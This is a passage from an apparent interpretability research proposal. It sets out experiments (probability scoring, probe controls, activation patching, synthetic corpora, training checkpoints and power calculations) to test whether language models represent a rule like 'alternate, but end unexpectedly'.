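Scoring only the more probable symbol could hide this effect. If the instruction raised the probability of a break from 0.1% to 10%, the model would still choose B every time, but D_s would be about 4.7. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear case of this in a model with 600 million parameters. The model answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, although half of the 1,200 conclusions did not follow. Yet the difference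 between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 89% of the time. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

The instruction may therefore have changed PaLM's probabilities even though it scored near zero on the A/B task, because a strong preference for continuing the pattern could have hidden the change.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) already uses part of this design, testing the same abstract patterns in English words, German words and symbols. The examples in each prompt share the test item's pattern but none of its words, and every word is a single token, so differences in tokenisation can't explain the result. The prompts contain no written instructions, so the A/B version would have to add them. It should also start half the sequences with B, in case the model is biased towards one letter.

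### Changing the rule while the pattern stays the same

A model that tracks a rule should update that rule when the user changes it, even if the next few symbols look the same under both rules. In this proposed test, the user writes, "Alternate between A and B. I will tell you when the next symbol is the last." Partway through the sequence, the user adds, "From now on, make the last symbol unexpected." The alternation continues as before.

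The new rule has no visible effect on the text until the ending. To find out when the model's behaviour changes, researchers can copy the conversation at each position, add "The next symbol is the last" to the copy, and record the probability of a break. They then discard the copy and continue the original sequence.

Rule tracking predicts that the probability will jump from about 5% to 95% immediately after the message and stay high however many symbols follow. In the log-odds model of belief, further alternation is not evidence against the new rule. A copying mechanism might instead become more likely to continue the pattern as more symbols follow.

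Forgetting could look like copying, so some conversations should replace the additional alternating symbols with unrelated text of the same length. If the probability of a break falls more with the symbols than with the unrelated text, that would favour copying. Any interruption might disturb the pattern, so another control would use a message of the same length that restates the original rule.

A word habit could also produce the immediate jump, so the experiment should include a later message that cancels the change, such as "End normally after all." The word "unexpected" remains in the conversation, but a model that tracks the current rule should go back to plain alternation.

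*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) uses a related design. Models build structures from one speaker's instructions, which are either literal or rely on context. A message then announces a different speaker, and the models keep building, with the earlier trials still in the conversation. They receive feedback after each trial, so either the feedback or the announcement could change their behaviour. The proposed test would give no feedback.

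Looking for a transferable state for the new rule at every symbol between the message and the ending may be misleading. Li and colleagues found just-in-time representations with both whole activations and function vectors, and both worked mainly at the colon before an answer.

### Probes that find too much

A linear probe could still test for information about the rule before the ending. But a successful probe might have learned to do the task itself, rather than revealing something the model had already computed.

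Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained one probe to predict a word's part of speech and another of the same kind on a control task. In the control task, every word had a fixed random label, so the probe had to memorise which label went with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

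| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex one is much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4 points.

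*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels can make the control task trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random parameters. Since the control score depends on both the activations and the probe, selectivity can't isolate the probe's contribution.

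For the A/B prompt, researchers could assign a random label to each wording of the instruction, train a control probe on those labels, and test it on the same wordings with new symbols. A high score would show that the probe can memorise wordings. A stronger safeguard is to test the real probe on wordings absent from its training data, where memorisation would not help.

Holding back wordings won't help if another feature always accompanies the rule. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy was 100% and fell to chance after they statistically removed the effects of data source, number of answer options and response length. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the effect of the source would also remove the effect of reasoning type,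 whether or not the model represented it. Statistical correction can't separate two variables that always occur together, so the experiment itself has to vary them independently.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates the effects of a prompt's context and format on probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested. It varies the two independently in a two-by-two design and finds that the probes mostly respond to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

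Probes can also get the answer from text the model has already written. After the model has written A, B, A, B, A, A, the repeated A shows that the pattern broke, so a probe should use activations from before the sixth symbol. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote out their conclusions, a classifier using only ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes on the activations. With more careful labels and a four-billion-parameter model, the classifier beat the probes by 12 to 13 points. Any study that probes completed responses should report such a baseline.

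### Moving "break the pattern" into another run

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information, so this protocol changes the activations. Proposed steps:

1. Run the model on "alternate, but end unexpectedly" and on "alternate", with A, B, A, B, A already written in both.
2. Copy an activation from the run with the unexpected ending into the plain run. Try different tokens and layers, and find where this most increases the probability of A.
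3. Fix the token and layer, then test the activation on symbols and lengths that played no part in finding it.

The table shows which symbol the plain run should favour after receiving the activation, depending on what the activation represents.

| Plain run | Break at the end | Break now | Write A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A (of six) | A | A | A |
| B, A, B, A, B (of six) | B | B | A |
| red, blue, red, blue, red (of six) | red | red | blue |
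| B, A, B, A, B, A, B (of eight) | B | B | A |
| A, B, A (of six) | B | A | A |

An effect on the first row alone would be almost useless for separating the two explanations. Success on the next three rows would rule out the possibility that the activation just represents "write A". The last row would show whether it represents a rule about the ending or an instruction to break the pattern immediately.

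New surface forms matter because vectors that affect behaviour can carry a lot of information about format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice examples, and the two were nearly perpendicular. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, an antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples promoted the beginnings of French words, and the multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

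They also looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. Vectors from these heads promoted "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. In each of four models, none of the top five heads by this measure were among the top five for function vectors. The more stable vectors generally had smaller effects when the formats matched and hardly any effect without examples. A model may therefore represent a concept abstractly while relying mainly on other, more format-specific components to produce its answer. If this also applies to meta-instructions, the state that best meets the paraphrase criterion might not be the one that most affects the output.

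A patch may also succeed because it does damage. If the inserted activation disrupts the model's record of the alternation, B becomes less probable and A more probable, even though the activation carried no rule. Dahiya and Blondin observed something similar in the early Pythia model that preferred repeated names. Replacing the activation at the second mention with one from another prompt improved the score difference between the right and wrong names by 0.953. A random vector of the same length improved it by 0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from disruption.

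The A/B test therefore needs random vectors of matching length as a control. The size of the effect also helps separate the two explanations, because losing track of the pattern might raise the probability of a break to about 50%, while copying a real rule should be able to raise it well above that. Researchers should also patch in the opposite direction, from "alternate" into "end unexpectedly", with the same control.

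A strong steering vector can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Adding a vector that is perpendicular to an activation and r times as long multiplies the activation's length by √(1 + r²). The activation becomes about 12% longer at r = 0.5 and more than three times as long at r = 3. Length isn't a complete test, so researchers should also check that the component along the steering direction stays within the range seen with written instructions, and that answers to unrelated questions don't get worse.

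Comparing against random directions is useful here too. Sahoo and colleagues tried 20 random directions and reported p = 0.286 for their steering effect. That matches 6/21, which they would get if five of the random directions worked at least as well as the chosen one.

Failure to find an effect can also be misleading. If the output changes only when two layers both carry the new state, patching either layer alone has no effect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report joint effects that suggest this could happen. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers to test at each token. That is feasible for a short prompt, but with so many tests it is even more important to choose the location on one set of items and confirm it on another.

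### Training on corpora with known confounds

Researchers who train small models can control which combinations of wording and rule appear in the training data, so they can be more certain of what a model has seen than researchers who rely on prompts in fictional languages.

In a proposed corpus, the invented word "dax" means plain alternation and "zup" means alternation with a broken ending. At first, every "dax" instruction begins with "Now" and every "zup" instruction begins with "Kindly", so a model can predict the ending from either the opening word or the invented word. A new corpus then uses each opening equally often with both rules, so that only the invented word predicts the ending. The main measurement is how the model responds to a mismatched instruction such as "Kindly dax" before and after this change.

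Researchers should also vary the proportion m of mismatched documents. If a model relies only on the opening word, its lowest possible average loss on the final symbol, in bits, is

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

This loss is 0.08 bits when 1% of documents are mismatched, 0.47 at 10% and 1 at 50%. Using the invented word could reduce it almost to zero. At 1%, learning the right cue would therefore reduce the loss only slightly, especially as only the final symbol depends on that cue.

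Choosing "zup" over "Kindly" still wouldn't show that the model represents a latent rule. Another test would add "vek", which means the same as "zup". During training, "zup" appears with letters and colours, but "vek" appears only with letters. If the model connects both words to a shared state, it should also be able to apply "vek" to colours. It should do much worse if it has only learned separate associations between each word and the sequences that accompanied it.

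But the model might learn a general procedure for "vek", such as repeating the preceding item, and apply it to colours without any connection to "zup". A comparison model should therefore see both words only with letters. If "vek" works much better with colours in the first model than in the comparison model, experience with "zup" must have helped. Patching the state from one word to the other could then test whether the two words share it.

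Each version needs several training runs. Li, Guo and Andreas found that GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, and that the order of the training data alone could determine which one a model learned. As a control, they also trained some models on random sequences, and this didn't affect the split. A similar control would show whether changing the corpus matters for reasons other than separating wording from rule.

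Even clear success would show only that a small transformer can learn a shared rule from this kind of data. Large models learn from much less orderly text and may not learn the same way.

### Following the behaviour through training

The last protocol repeats the earlier tests on checkpoints saved throughout a model's training. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure D_s for every surface form, induction head activity, and the effect of patching "break the pattern" into a plain run.

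If the model develops a shared state for the rule, its performance on different paraphrases and symbols should improve at about the same time, and the patch should become more effective on new symbols then too. If the model relies on surface matching, it should improve first on common phrasings and later, or not at all, on rare ones. If there are many partial mechanisms, the model might learn to alternate, to stop after six symbols and to break the pattern at quite different times.

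These experiments need closely spaced checkpoints. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of OLMo3 on prompts where the answers to worked examples formed a misleading pattern. For instance, after 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, the model had to solve 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continued the sequence of answers would give 4.

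| Training text read | Accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion tokens | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion tokens | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion tokens | 81.7% |

Testing only the first and last of these checkpoints would make the ability look stable, and testing only the middle one would make it look absent. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable during training, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the collapse. Wen and colleagues found similar jumps when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, which suggests that the jumps aren't just an effect of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

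They propose that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity. This fits the changes in behaviour, but a direct test would also have to track the components. Dahiya and Blondin's work on repeated names is a good model for this. They selected attention heads using one set of prompts, then tested the same heads on others. They also used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip in accuracy, and found the same dip in nine more training runs.

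Written instructions may have little effect on base models, so these measurements should continue through instruction tuning. They should also include more than the heads that matter in the final model, because different heads may have performed the same function earlier in training.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model breaks the pattern correctly 70% of the time and guessing would give 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, a two-sided test needs approximately

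n = [1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 47

independent trials. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. An exact binomial test needs slightly more, about 49, because the number of correct answers can only be a whole number. If the true rate were 60%, the same formula would give 194.

Comparing two conditions takes more trials than comparing one condition against a known chance rate. To distinguish a rate of 70% with familiar symbols from 50% with new ones, researchers would need about 93 trials in each condition.

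These numbers assume that every trial provides new information. Running the same prompt repeatedly with no randomness gives only one trial, and prompts from a shared template are likely to succeed or fail together. If each template produces k trials and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With ten trials per template and a correlation of 0.3 between trials from the same template, the required number of trials rises by a factor of 3.7, from 47 independent trials to 174, or about 18 templates with ten trials each. Dahiya and Blondin account for this correlation by resampling whole templates before resampling items within them, and Villuri and colleagues resample whole logical structures. For the A/B prompt, adding new wordings and patterns would therefore usually help more than replacing A and B with hundreds of other letter pairs.
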